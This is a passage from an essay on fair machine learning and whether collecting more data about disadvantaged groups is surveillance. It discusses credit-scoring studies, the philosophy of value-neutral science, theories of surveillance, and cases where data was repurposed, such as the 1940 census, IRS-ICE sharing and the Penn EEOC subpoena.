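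Bank account records are the main candidate for this extra data. According to PYMNTS's *AI Rewrites Lending for Borrowers FICO Scores Miss*, the leadership of the OCC, which regulates national banks in the US, says alternative data can help lenders serve people whom traditional credit models represent poorly. The most detailed recent test is in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a report from the non-profit FinRegLab with funding from JP Morgan Chase and Capital One. Zhao and Cochran used both a standard statistical model and a more flexible machine learning model to predict whether people would default on a new account within a year, first from credit files alone and then with bank records of income, spending and balances added.

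Subtracting their AUC figures for different groups gives these gaps:

| Model and data | Gap between higher and lower incomes | Gap between White and Black or Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, credit files | 0.0485 | 0.0245 |
| Standard model, bank records added | 0.0485 | 0.0258 |
| Machine learning, credit files | 0.0413 | 0.0142 |
| Machine learning, bank records added | 0.0367 | 0.0119 |

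With the standard model, bank records improved predictions for every group, but they narrowed the two gaps only when used with machine learning, and then only a little. Switching to machine learning narrowed the gaps more than adding bank records did, and required no new data about anybody. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, likewise found that a machine learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled low-quality data better.

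Blattner and Nelson's machine learning models did not narrow the gap in this way, and it isn't clear why. One difference is that their study included people whom mortgage lenders had refused, whereas Zhao and Cochran studied only people who had recently obtained credit. Still, a lender should probably try a better model on its existing files before asking group B for bank statements.

Some people also lose access to loans when lenders use bank records. Zhao and Cochran simulated a cautious lender that approves people whose predicted default risk is at most 3%. When this lender added bank records to the standard model, the approval rate rose from 69.9% to 70.8% among people with higher incomes and fell from 40.3% to 38.5% among people with lower incomes.

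Some of the new refusals were correct, since the lender approved 5.6% of the lower-income people who went on to default, down from 6.7%. That is a fall of 1.1 points, but approvals of all lower-income people fell by 1.8 points, so approvals must have fallen by at least 1.8 points among those who did repay. By the equal opportunity test, the extra feature made this lender less fair to lower-income people, even though it made the predictions about them more accurate.

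A likely reason is that bank records reveal income, which US credit scores leave out. Lower-income people in the sample defaulted more often (5.0% versus 1.8%), so learning someone's income can push their predicted risk above 3% even if they would have repaid. With machine learning, the effect was about half as large. Approval rates for Black and Hispanic people hardly changed with the standard model and rose by half a percentage point with machine learning.

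The study included too few people with thin files to show whether bank records help them. Of more than 400,000 people, only about 2,000 had no traditional credit score, and about 3,000 had a score but no more than two accounts. Zhao and Cochran considered these numbers too small for reliable results, but they expect that bank records would have helped more if the sample had included more such people. That is plausible, since a machine learning model that used only bank records reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the credit score, so bank records would at least give a lender some useful information.

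They also estimate that bank records would let lenders score 18 to 40 million more US adults. The upper figure is too high because it is based on an estimate, using 2010 percentages, that about 50 million adults have no score. The US consumer finance regulator's more recent estimate, which the same report cites, is about 32 million for 2020.

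## What it would mean for data collection to be value-neutral

Extra data narrows the error gap in some cases but not others, and Cooper's objection would apply even if it always did. Cooper calls the assumption that data collection is value-neutral "clearly false" without defining the term, which can mean at least three things. Collection is neutral in purpose if it serves no side, and neutral in measurement if the categories and outcomes in the records favour no one. It is neutral in effect if its burdens and uses are evenly distributed.

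### One field on a hospital form

In an invented example, a hospital's emergency department uses a program to predict which patients will need intensive care. The hospital adds an ethnicity field to its registration form.

Suppose the managers ask patients about their race because they suspect the program overlooks seriously ill Black patients. Patients describe themselves in their own words, and answering takes everyone ten seconds. The managers find no gap and change nothing. The measurement and the effect are about as neutral as they could be, but the purpose was to help one group, and few people would object to that.

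Suppose a hospital adds an ethnicity field to its patient form only because the health ministry wants population totals. The field has six boxes for people of European descent and one for everyone from Asia. Nobody has used the totals yet, so nobody has gained or lost anything except the ten seconds it takes to answer. The measurement still isn't neutral, because the answers can't be used to check whether a program works badly for Vietnamese patients but not Indian ones. Once someone relies on the totals, the effect will probably be uneven too.

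Data collection can also be uneven only in its effect. For example, a ministry may want totals and use good categories, but some patients may fear that their answers will reach the immigration authorities, and a few may stay away from the hospital.

Claims of neutrality can serve the interests of those who make them. Weinberg recounts Ochigame's history of US credit-scoring companies, which in the 1970s appealed to statistical objectivity to stop laws that would have banned their scores. Weinberg also cites Barocas, who thinks companies have used research on fair machine learning to justify collecting more data.

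### Whether anyone holds the view under attack

Cooper and Abrams infer that the work they criticize assumes data collection is neutral, writing that "it seems like this work poses data collection as a value-neutral solution". They quote nobody who calls it neutral. Their reasons concern surveillance and how unequally it falls, so they are mainly disputing that data collection is neutral in its effects.

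The researchers they criticise want to reduce errors about a group that systems serve badly, and they don't claim that this purpose is neutral. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta and colleagues even describe their use of group labels as being in the spirit of "fair affirmative action".

Chen, Noriega-Campero, Dutta and their colleagues all acknowledge that collecting data has costs. Chen and colleagues describe costs to the institution, such as paying experts to label records, and think the benefits often outweigh them in high-stakes uses. Their warning about feedback loops concerns harm to other people, but it is one sentence near the end. Noriega-Campero and colleagues come closer to the critics' concern by naming monetary, opportunity and privacy costs to the people being assessed, but they leave those costs to future work. In the longer version of their paper,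 Dutta and colleagues call data collection the "associated cost" of overcoming the difference in separability, and they reply to the charge of undue burden. It is unclear whether Cooper had seen that version.

These costs have no influence on what the methods recommend. The budget in Noriega-Campero and colleagues' method limits only the average number of features per person. With two groups of equal size, taking nine features from everyone uses the same budget as taking five from each person in group A and thirteen from each person in group B. The method simply prefers whichever split gives better error rates. To take account of who pays, it would need a separate figure for each group, such as

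burden on group *g* = (1/n_g) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

where n_g is the number of people in the group, the sums run over those people and the features each of them supplies, and cᵢⱼ is what it costs person *i* to supply feature *j*. Cooper calls the burden of surveillance an "unexplored objective function", and this is one way to write it down. Dutta and colleagues' theorem has no cost term at all. Because another feature can never reduce separability in their setting, someone who cared only about separability would never have a reason to stop collecting.

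Bakker and colleagues are a partial exception. According to Cooper and Abrams, they attached a cost to each feature but made it the same for everyone, even though disclosing gender identity, for example, is riskier for transgender people.

The charge is therefore too strong as worded. These researchers mention the burdens of collecting data, and Cooper and Abrams acknowledge that some of them do. It would be fair to charge only that the methods don't account for who bears those burdens. A method that leaves out a burden leads to the same recommendation as one that counts it as zero, whatever its designers believe.

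The critics' suggestion fits this narrower charge. They want researchers to state openly that they are relying on surveillance, then treat it as a constraint and ask how much of it is tolerable. They say the answer may be none, or may be a small set of high-quality features, in which case some versions of active fairness would pass. *What Is Fairness?* (2022), written by researchers who work on machine learning methods, similarly calls for people outside the field to answer the questions about values after public discussion, and for developers to evaluate models against those answers.

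### False answers in the records

Label bias is a failure of neutral measurement in the outcomes from which a program learns, so it can defeat the remedy of collecting more data. As *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the "bias" in this term suggests discrimination, unlike the statistical bias in Chen and colleagues' equation.

Cooper and Abrams use the example of redlining, the practice by which US lenders refused loans in neighbourhoods where many Black people lived. In their account, lenders marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters, so a program trained on those records will keep predicting that Black people who would repay will default. The result is the same whether or not the false labels were deliberate. They compare this to training a program on photographs of Pomeranians labelled as cats, which leads it to label Pomeranians as cats too.

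A hypothetical example shows how this distorts the measurement of accuracy. Of 100 past applicants from group B, 80 would have repaid. Loan officers approved 50 of those 80 and rejected the other 30, along with the 20 who would have defaulted. The records therefore list 50 applicants as good risks and 50 as bad.

| | Agrees with the records | Right about repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Program that copies the loan officers | 100% | 70% |
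| Program that identifies everyone who would repay | 70% | 100% |

A lender that checks its programs against the records will prefer the worse one. If the officers judged group A correctly, the copying program will appear to have no error gap. Replacing it with the better program will seem to lower accuracy and open a gap of 30 percentage points, because 30 correct approvals will contradict the records and count as mistakes. Cooper and Abrams argue that accuracy measured this way has past unfairness built into it, so the supposed trade-off between accuracy and fairness is really one between unfairness and fairness. More records from the same officers would only help the program copy their decisions more exactly.

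The redlining example works only if the program learns from the lender's past decisions. If it learns from repayment records instead, redlined applicants are missing from the data because they never had a loan to repay. Cooper and Abrams concede that they simplified the example by leaving out the use of postcodes as a stand-in for race, but that is a separate issue. A record can also be correct and still reflect an injustice, as when a lender charges someone more because of their race and the higher payments push them into default.

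In the hospital, label bias could make the new field useless for its purpose. Suppose the program learns from who was admitted to intensive care, and doctors used to dismiss Black patients' reports of pain. Those patients then appear in the records as not having needed intensive care. When the program sends similar patients home, the managers will count its predictions as correct and find no gap.

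Cooper and Abrams, citing Dutta and colleagues, accuse researchers of contradicting themselves by admitting that the recorded labels are unreliable and then assuming that they are true. This seems to misread Dutta and colleagues, who model the distortion as being in the features, such as a test score that reflects ability less reliably in the disadvantaged group. They assume that the labels are correct and say so in both the text and a footnote. That assumption is often false, and it is the closest any of these researchers come to claiming neutrality, but it is explicit and consistent with the rest of the model.

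### Categories

Someone also has to decide which categories go on the hospital's form. In the data Chen and colleagues used, intensive care patients had described themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic, White or Other. "Other" was the second-largest group, with 14.8% of patients, and the program made the most errors about patients in it. A hospital can't do much with that finding, because the label "Other" doesn't show who these patients are or what they have in common.

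In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the sociologists Bowker and Star studied classification systems, from lists of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argue that every set of categories makes some things visible and hides others, and that people who don't fit can suffer for it. South African officials assigned each person a race, which determined where they could live and whom they could marry, and these assignments could split up families. Weinberg's survey includes related criticism of fairness research. Hanna and colleagues object that the research treats racial categories as natural and objective, and Benthall and Haynes argue that race is a political category, not an inherent property of people.

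A hospital still needs some version of these categories to detect whether doctors treat people differently according to the race they take them to be. But it has to choose the categories for the purpose at hand, and a good choice for one trait may be a bad one for another. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, criticises technical papers that define a group variable as "race or gender" and then treat the two alike. Age changes predictably, gender can change unpredictably, and race usually stays the same but depends on context, so a hospital that copies old labels from another database will get different kinds of mistakes for each trait.

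Race and gender categories also leave people out in different ways. Fairness research commonly uses only Black and White for race, and only men and women for gender. A researcher might reasonably count multiracial patients separately or within another racial group, but counting non-binary patients as men or women contradicts the meaning of "non-binary."

Wang also describes a widely used test of stereotypes in language models. Its designers collected real stereotypes and applied each one to every group on their list, so the test counts "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, though the real stereotype is closer to the opposite. Wang thinks some methods can work for more than one trait. The same measure of pay gaps may work for race, sex and disability, but researchers should explain why a method suits each new trait.

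### Whether "not neutral" means "wrong"

A lack of value-neutrality is not in itself a reason to reject data collection. Philosophers of science have long argued that research can't be value-neutral. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

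Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability itself means accepting a claim. Jeffrey's reply also would not help the hospital much. Its program can estimate a patient's risk at 30%, but someone has to choose the level of risk that triggers an alarm, and someone had to decide what to record about patients.

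*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended Rudner's argument to these earlier stages. One of its cases is research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. Leaning towards calling borderline slides cancerous risks overregulation, while leaning the other way risks harm to public health.

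In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas separates two roles for values. They may be direct reasons for choosing what to study and for judging which methods are ethical. But when researchers judge what the evidence shows, values may affect only how much evidence they require. Concern for Black patients is thus a good reason to add the ethnicity field and to investigate even weak signs of a gap, but not to report a gap that the data don't support.

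No remedy would be acceptable if it had to be neutral. Lowering a cutoff for one group changes who suffers from the program's mistakes, and even building a better model requires someone to decide which errors matter most. Cooper and Abrams can hardly require neutrality, because they defend affirmative action by arguing that strictly equal treatment can perpetuate past unfairness. If data collection isn't neutral, it needs a justification, but to show that it is wrong, they need their other two claims, that it is surveillance and that it burdens the wrong people.

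### Leaving the field off the form

Declining to collect data is not neutral either. A form without an ethnicity question in effect puts every patient in the same group. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 seriously ill patients, 900 from the ethnic majority and 100 from a minority. The program misses 90 of the majority patients (10%) and 25 of the minority patients (25%). Without ethnicity data, the managers see only that it missed 115 of the 1,000 patients (11.5%), which they may well find acceptable. If the program missed minority patients at the same rate as majority patients, it would miss 10 of them instead of 25.

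Majority patients lose nothing from the missing field. Some minority patients gain because they keep private a fact they had reason to hide, while others lose because nobody notices that the program is failing them. The choice of whether to collect more data also arises with features. In the longer version of their paper, Dutta and colleagues observe that patients who report pain would rather a doctor spend more time and run more tests than dismiss them.

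None of this shows that the hospital should add the field. It might be able to detect the gap less intrusively, and the benefit depends on what the managers do next. If they wouldn't change the program regardless of what they found, patients would be taking a risk without any benefit.

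## When collecting data is surveillance, and how its purpose can change

Cooper and Abrams write that data collection is "often a form of surveillance" and cite several works in support, but they don't define surveillance, and scholars disagree about how much the word covers. The broadest definition covers nearly every application form, including many that nobody minds. Surveillance is much easier to condemn under narrower definitions, but then collecting some of the data that fairness researchers want doesn't count as surveillance.

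### Four accounts of surveillance

In *Surveillance Studies* (2007), the sociologist David Lyon defines surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details, for "purposes of influence, management, protection or direction". The invented lender's application form easily fits this definition because it collects details about one person at a time, follows a set procedure, is part of the lender's daily work and helps the lender decide whom to trust with money. A nurse who checks a patient's pulse every hour also fits, as Lyon intends. In *Surveillance Society* (2001), he had compared surveillance to watching over a child who might run into the road, and argued that it involves both care and control.

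By Lyon's definition, Cooper and Abrams are right that collecting data is often surveillance. But calling it surveillance only describes it, and they still have to explain what is wrong with a particular case.

Lyon's two books define surveillance differently, and the difference matters for training records. The 2001 definition includes data that cannot identify anyone, so removing the names from a file does not settle whether collecting it was surveillance. The definition also requires that the collector aim to influence or manage the people who supplied the data. The nurses who wrote the intensive care notes in Chen and colleagues' study were watching over their patients, but the researchers who reused the notes were not. If a hospital later used the program trained on those notes, it would be watching new patients.

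The philosopher Michel Foucault was more interested in what being watched does to people. *Discipline and Punish* (1975) describes Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell but the prisoners can't see the guard. They never know when someone is looking, so they behave as if someone always is. Foucault also describes the examination, by which a school, army or hospital turns each person into a written "case" that its staff can rank, compare and correct. Officials can then combine the files to describe whole groups and calculate the gaps between people. Measuring an error gap uses records in this way, although its purpose is to correct the lender, not the applicant.

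On Foucault's account, whether data collection disciplines people depends largely on whether they change their behaviour because of the record. Suppose people in group B learn that the lender reads a year of bank statements, and some of them stop sending money to relatives in case it looks bad. The lender is then disciplining them, even if all its predictions are accurate. An audit of old decisions does not discipline applicants who never hear about the audit.

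Simone Browne, a scholar of Black studies, thinks the history of surveillance should give slavery the central place that Foucault gives the prison. In *Dark Matters* (2015), she uses the term "racializing surveillance" for surveillance that draws and enforces racial boundaries, often with discriminatory or violent results. For example, eighteenth-century New York laws required enslaved Black and Indigenous people to make themselves visible by carrying a light if they went out after dark without a white person.

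A rule that only applicants from group B must send bank statements has a similar form, although the lender means to help and the consequences are far milder. A race question that everyone answers does not have this form unless someone later uses the answers to treat people differently. Browne also discusses the Book of Negroes, a ledger in which British officials recorded about 3,000 Black people leaving New York by ship in 1783. The officials described people's bodies in degrading terms, but for many of those people the entry was also evidence of their freedom.

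Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) distinguishes data that a company uses to improve its service from "behavioural surplus", the additional data that it turns into predictions about people and sells to others. If the lender used group B's bank statements only to correct its mistakes about applicants, that use would probably be acceptable under this distinction. Selling the applicants' spending patterns to advertisers would not be. Zuboff's account is about companies and was not designed for public hospitals or census offices, so it gives little support to an objection against those institutions.

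Calling a practice surveillance under Lyon's definition and then condemning it by association with the lantern laws would be a mistake. Cooper and Abrams partly avoid this mistake because they also object to unequal watching and unfair burdens. But their historical examples, which include the tracking of Martin Luther King and of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, mostly involve hostile watching. They show what can happen to a group that a government can track, but not that a lender's form is the same kind of thing.

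### Five questions to ask about a particular case

The differences between these accounts suggest some practical tests:

1. Can anyone identify the person? Removing names is often not enough. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a postcode, date of birth and sex were together unique to 87% of people in the US. A later estimate by Philippe Golle was 63%.
2. Is the collection systematic, or does it happen only once?
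3. Can the person refuse without losing something they need?
4. Does whoever holds the data have power over the person?
5. Could someone use the data against the person, now or later?

Identifiability and regularity help show whether a practice is surveillance. The other three questions better indicate how much harm it might do. The table applies all five to a national census, a medical test, a loan file, a dataset researchers scraped (copied automatically) from the web, and a single fairness audit.

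| | Identifiable | Systematic | Can refuse | Holder has power over the person | Usable against the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Yes, on the original forms | Yes | No, in the US refusal is an offence | Yes | Yes, if the law allows it or changes |
| Medical test | Yes | Usually, as part of a lasting record | Yes, at some risk to health | Some, with a duty to the patient | Yes, if it reaches an insurer, employer or the state |
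| Loan file | Yes | Yes | Only by giving up the loan | Yes | Yes, this is part of its purpose |
| Scraped dataset | Often | Yes | No, most people don't know | Not the researchers, but perhaps others with a copy | Yes |
| One-off audit | For a short time | No | Depends on how the auditor gets the labels | No, if the auditor is independent | Hardly, if the auditor deletes the labels |

The loan file does worst. This weakens Noriega-Campero and colleagues' comparison with hospital tests, because a doctor orders another test to treat the patient, while a lender that asks for bank statements is deciding whether to deal with the applicant at all. Patients also have reasons to worry about where their results go, but the doctor normally wants the same outcome as they do.

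The scraped dataset is harder to judge. Suppose a university lab downloads a million public posts written in African American English to stop moderation programs from mislabeling the dialect as abuse. The lab removes the usernames, but anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find out who wrote it. The lab has no power over the writers and no wish to influence them, so by Lyon's 2001 definition it isn't carrying out surveillance. But if it publishes the dataset, a police force or an employer can download a collection of posts by mostly Black writers who never had a chance to refuse.

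An audit can be much safer. An outside auditor might receive the race and sex of 10,000 past applicants, calculate the lender's error rates, publish the totals and delete the labels within a month. This examines the lender and involves no routine attention to any applicant. Published totals can still reveal private information when a group is small. If one branch had two disabled borrowers and the auditor reports that all disabled borrowers there defaulted, anyone who knows them learns that they defaulted. And if the lender keeps the labels to repeat the audit every year, it has built a permanent register of its customers' race and disability.

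So Cooper's objection applies most strongly to new features, such as the bank statements, and least to group labels that an independent auditor holds briefly. How strongly it applies to training records depends on where they come from and who can get copies.

### How purposes change

A person who hands over data can't know who will hold it in ten years or what the law will then allow. Data collected harmlessly can become a means of control through repurposing, which means using it for something other than its original purpose.

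Fairness research itself relies on repurposed data, such as the hospital notes that Chen and colleagues used and the marketing dataset that Blattner and Nelson used. A complete ban on repurposing would therefore stop much of the work that finds error gaps. EU data protection law allows organisations to reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one, and it treats research and statistics as compatible if there are suitable safeguards. The US has no such general law. Its Privacy Act restricts what federal agencies do with personal records but has broad exceptions, so a lot depends on the separate laws for census forms, tax returns and health programmes.

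### The 1940 census and Japanese Americans

US census takers in 1940 recorded everyone's race, and "Japanese" was one of the categories. The law allowed the Census Bureau to use the answers only for statistics and prohibited it from publishing anything that identified an individual.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Using the Census Bureau's archives, the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found that the bureau issued its first tables on the Japanese American population two days later. It then gave the army counts for small areas, in some cities down to individual blocks. During 1942 the army removed about 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, about two-thirds of them US citizens, and most spent years in camps. In its final report on the removal, the army called the 1940 census the "most important single source of information" before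 the removal.

Those tables contained no names, so nobody had to break the confidentiality law to make them. A count of the Japanese residents on each block identifies no one, but soldiers can use it to decide which streets to go to. The first of the five questions therefore misses that data can endanger a group without identifying any of its members.

In March 1942 Congress lifted the ban on releasing individual census answers by passing the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give them to other agencies for use in the war. Seltzer and Anderson reported in 2007 that the Census Bureau had used this power in August 1943. It gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area within about a week of the Treasury's request.

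Defenders of the bureau can point out that the army didn't need the census to find people on the West Coast. It put up posters ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry to report, and nearly all did. The government had also registered non-citizens in 1940 under a different law. The removal would probably have happened without the census, although the army's report suggests it would have been harder to plan. In 2000 the bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for its part in the removal.

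The wartime power expired in 1947, and US law again restricts census answers to statistical uses, which still include counts for small areas. In 2002 and 2003 the bureau gave customs and homeland security officials tables counting people of Arab ancestry, the second time by ZIP code. The officials said they wanted to know which airports needed signs in Arabic. Similar counts also do a lot of good. For example, courts rely on them to enforce the Voting Rights Act, because they can't tell whether a district map weakens minority voters without knowing where those voters live.

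### Tax and Medicaid records

For decades the US tax agency, the IRS, encouraged immigrants without legal status to file tax returns and told them it would keep their details confidential. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, could ask the IRS for the addresses of people it was investigating. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS sent it about 47,000.

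US law makes tax returns confidential but has an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The government relied on this exception, arguing that people who stay in the country after a final removal order may be committing a crime. Judge Dabney Friedrich accepted that the agreement fell within the exception and refused to block it in May 2025, before the addresses were shared. But the exception requires, among other things, that the agency requesting the information supply the taxpayer's name and address, and ICE was trying to find out where people lived. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the arrangement in November 2025.

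The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order on 8 September 2026 (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, Reuters). The three judges were unanimous (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). Their decision concerned a preliminary injunction, so it does not end the case. Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that they found the arrangement "likely violates the law" and that the coalition of groups challenging it had standing, meaning the right to sue. Standing matters here because a taxpayer may never find out that the IRS has shared their address. The confidentiality law stopped further sharing, but only after tens of thousands of addresses had reached ICE.

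The law protected the records of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, less well. Immigrants without legal status can't get full federal coverage, but hospitals can bill the programme for their emergency care, so it holds records about them. In June 2025 health officials gave data on people enrolled in several states to Homeland Security, and in July they agreed to let ICE search the records of about 79 million people. A group of states sued, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred the use of those states' data for immigration enforcement, partly because the government had abandoned a long-standing policy without properly explaining why.

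In December 2025 Judge Chhabria partly lifted the ban, allowing ICE to obtain basic details such as addresses and immigration status because immigration law clearly authorised agencies to share them. The ban still covered medical information and data about citizens and lawful residents. The results for tax and health records differed in large part because of how Congress wrote the laws. It set detailed conditions for sharing tax returns, which a judge could compare with what the IRS had done, but a separate immigration law allowed agencies to share the basic Medicaid details.

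The government argues that one agency should be able to act on information that another already holds, and that checking immigration status protects money meant for people entitled to it. Governments compare records in this way to catch tax evasion and benefit fraud, often with public support. But someone who went to an emergency department did not choose to report to the immigration authorities, and others may now avoid treatment for fear that those authorities will get their records. Hospitals would then also have fewer records from which to learn how to treat people like them.

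### Jewish employees at the University of Pennsylvania

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, demanded information about Jewish employees at the University of Pennsylvania. This case resembles the dispute over fairness data more closely than the other two do, because the agency said its aim was to protect the people it wanted to identify.

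In late 2023 Penn's president publicly described a series of antisemitic incidents on campus. EEOC commissioner Andrea Lucas responded with a formal charge that the university had subjected Jewish employees to harassment, and in July 2025 the agency issued a subpoena. The Volokh Conspiracy's *EEOC May Subpoena Penn's Records as to "Jewish-Related Organizations"* (2026) reprints the court's summary of the subpoena. The agency asked for the names of employees who had reported antisemitic harassment, and for the personal phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses of employees in Jewish-related organisations and the Jewish Studies Program. It also asked for the contact details of employees who attended listening sessions on antisemitism in March 2024 or received a survey about it.

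The sessions were part of a university task force's work on antisemitism. According to a court filing by the American Association of University Professors and others (AAUP 2026), the sessions were confidential, and the agency wanted the notes as well as the names. This repurposing is subtler than in the census or tax cases, because the university and the agency both said they wanted to combat antisemitism. But the employees who spoke to the task force had not agreed to speak to the federal government.

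Wiessner (2026) reported in *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names* that Penn handed over nearly 900 pages of documents but withheld the personal details. Penn offered instead to tell all its employees about the investigation and how to contact the agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Trustees of the University of Pennsylvania*. Many of the people the agency meant to protect took Penn's side. A group of more than 150 mainly Jewish professors supported the agency's efforts against antisemitism but told the court that they feared the scope of the subpoena, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies the responsible use of AI, recommends that when fighting discrimination conflicts with avoiding surveillance, the groups a project is supposed to help should have the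 central role. The EEOC's method gave the people it meant to help little say, since they could decline an interview but could not stop the agency from getting their phone numbers.

In March 2026 Judge Gerald Pappert ordered Penn to comply with most of the subpoena. The best case for the agency is his reasoning that investigators need to speak to possible victims without the employer listening, and that people may be afraid to come forward if the invitation comes from the employer they would be accusing. A former federal official told reporters that investigators often ask for the identities of employees of a particular religion, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Penn Must Turn Over Information on Jewish Employees to EEOC* (2026). Pappert exempted three Jewish organisations and did not require Penn to disclose which group any employee belonged to.

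Pappert called comparisons with Nazi Germany "unfortunate and inappropriate". The more practical worry was that the information would spread. Groups that had joined the case on Penn's side cited a March 2025 presidential order on sharing data between agencies, and Penn's side also cited reports that officials had forced the Social Security Administration to hand over private information. Pappert found no evidence that the EEOC would have to share what it collected, and noted that civil rights law forbids its staff to make such information public before legal proceedings begin. That ban protects against publication, but it is weaker protection against sharing with other agencies. The addresses that the IRS gave to ICE were useful for immigration enforcement without being made public.

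The two sides also disagreed about whether the list would discourage people from taking part in Jewish life on campus. According to the ACLU of Pennsylvania, lawyers for the groups supporting Penn argued that employees would fear joining organisations or discussing sensitive subjects if this could lead to government surveillance. Foucault described this effect. Pappert replied that nobody had produced evidence of it. Such evidence is difficult to get before a list exists, but a court can't assume that the fear would change what people do.

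In April Pappert paused the order while Penn appealed. The EEOC had said that a higher court could tell it to destroy the data, but Pappert answered that this would not undo the original disclosure, in a decision quoted in Reason's *Juge Reaffirms*. He also rejected the idea that the agency could instead contact all of Penn's more than 20,000 employees, because its resources were limited. Pappert regarded a request limited to people connected with Jewish life as narrower and therefore better. To critics, that limit turned the request into one for a list of Jews. Active fairness raises the same conflict, because collecting extra data only from group B means collecting less data overall but singles out that group.

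The agency withdrew the subpoena in July 2026, and Penn dropped its appeal. Penn said that none of the personal contact information had been disclosed, although the wider investigation could continue. The groups that had joined the case continued their own appeal, and on 6 October a federal appeals court cancelled Pappert's original order. *AAUP Nets Legal Victory Against EEOC in Penn Case* (Whitford, 2026) quotes Lorena Grundy, one of the groups' leaders, as saying that the order would never have bound other courts but might have persuaded them. Because the agency had already withdrawn its demand, the cancellation leaves open whether a similar demand would be lawful.

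Pappert had rejected the constitutional arguments about privacy and freedom of association, so the employees' details stayed out of government hands mainly because of the pause and the agency's withdrawal. Penn also keeps no list of its employees by religion, so the EEOC had to ask it to assemble one from club memberships and event records, which gave people time to object. But without such a list, Penn would find it hard to check whether it promotes Jewish employees less often than others.

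## Which groups are recorded more, and where they are recorded less

Cooper's objection depends partly on the factual claim that institutions already collect more data about disadvantaged groups. Police and welfare agencies do, but medical researchers collect less. The table compares Black people's share of five kinds of record with their share of the population. The figures for police searches come from the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025), the DNA database figures from Computer Weekly, the food assistance figures from the US Department of Agriculture, and the drug trial figures from the US drug regulator, the FDA. The figures for genomic studies come from *A Roadmap to Increase Diversity in Genomic Studies* (Fatumo and colleagues, 2022).

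| Record | Share of the record | Share of the population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches, England and Wales, year to March 2025 | 15.6% | 4.0% | 3.9 |
| UK police DNA database | 7.5% | 4% | 1.9 |
| US food assistance, 2023 | 26% | 13% | 2.0 |
| Trials of newly approved US drugs, 2020 | 8% | 13% | 0.6 |
| Genomic studies worldwide, 2021 (African ancestry) | 1.1% | at least 17% | under 0.1 |

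These comparisons are rough because the food assistance records don't list race for about one person in six, and many of the drug trials recruited patients outside the US. But the differences are too large for these problems alone to explain.

### Police, welfare and immigration records

Police in England and Wales searched Black people at 4.9 times the rate for White people in the year to March 2025. They carried out 125 searches per 1,000 Black men aged 18 to 34, and 24 per 1,000 White men of the same age. The ratio was highest, at 8.8, for searches under a power that doesn't require officers to suspect the person they search. It was 1.3 for searches related to criminal damage.

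The overall ratio falls to 3.8 if one counts only people who stated their own ethnicity. Jones (2026) uses this figure in *Stop and Search*, a minister's answer to Parliament. Self-stated ethnicity is missing for 18% of searches, and the Home Office thinks it is missing more often for ethnic minorities. The higher ratio uses the officer's impression of ethnicity in those cases, so leaving those people out made the disparity look smaller.

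The Metropolitan Police reply in *Record stop and search find rate helps Met remove thousands of weapons* that Black males under 25 in London were an estimated 9.1 times more likely than their White peers to be murdered in 2026, so searches for weapons might protect the group that police search most. Across England and Wales, officers found something in 29.9% of searches of Black people and 28.4% of searches of White people, which suggests that the grounds for searching were about equally good on average. But these averages can hide differences between searches, and the Mayor of London says that the grounds officers give for searching Black Londoners are vaguer and more subjective.

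That argument concerns whether the police have good reasons for their searches. The premise at issue is only that they search and record some groups more, which they do. Because find rates were similar, searches that found nothing were nearly as unequal as searches overall, with almost five times as many per head for Black people.

Local figures need more care. Dorset Police's *Q4 stop and search performance report 2025/26* gives a ratio of 13 to 1, but only about 27 of the 481 searches were of Black people, some of whom may have lived elsewhere. The pattern also differs within groups. In Hertfordshire, police searched Black people over three times as often as White people between 2020 and 2023. But *Report into Stop and Search Disproportionality in Hertfordshire*, by McSharry, Addo and colleagues, found that police searched Black women under 35 less often than White women of the same age.

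An arrest can leave a person's DNA profile on file for years. The UK's database held profiles of about 6.15 million people in March 2025, the great majority of whom police had arrested, according to the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2025). The database is useful to the police, as 65.7% of the crime scene profiles they loaded that year matched someone on file. With special approval, they can also search it for close relatives of whoever left a sample. They did so only 39 times that year, but such searches mean that unequal records also expose the parents, children and siblings of the people in them.

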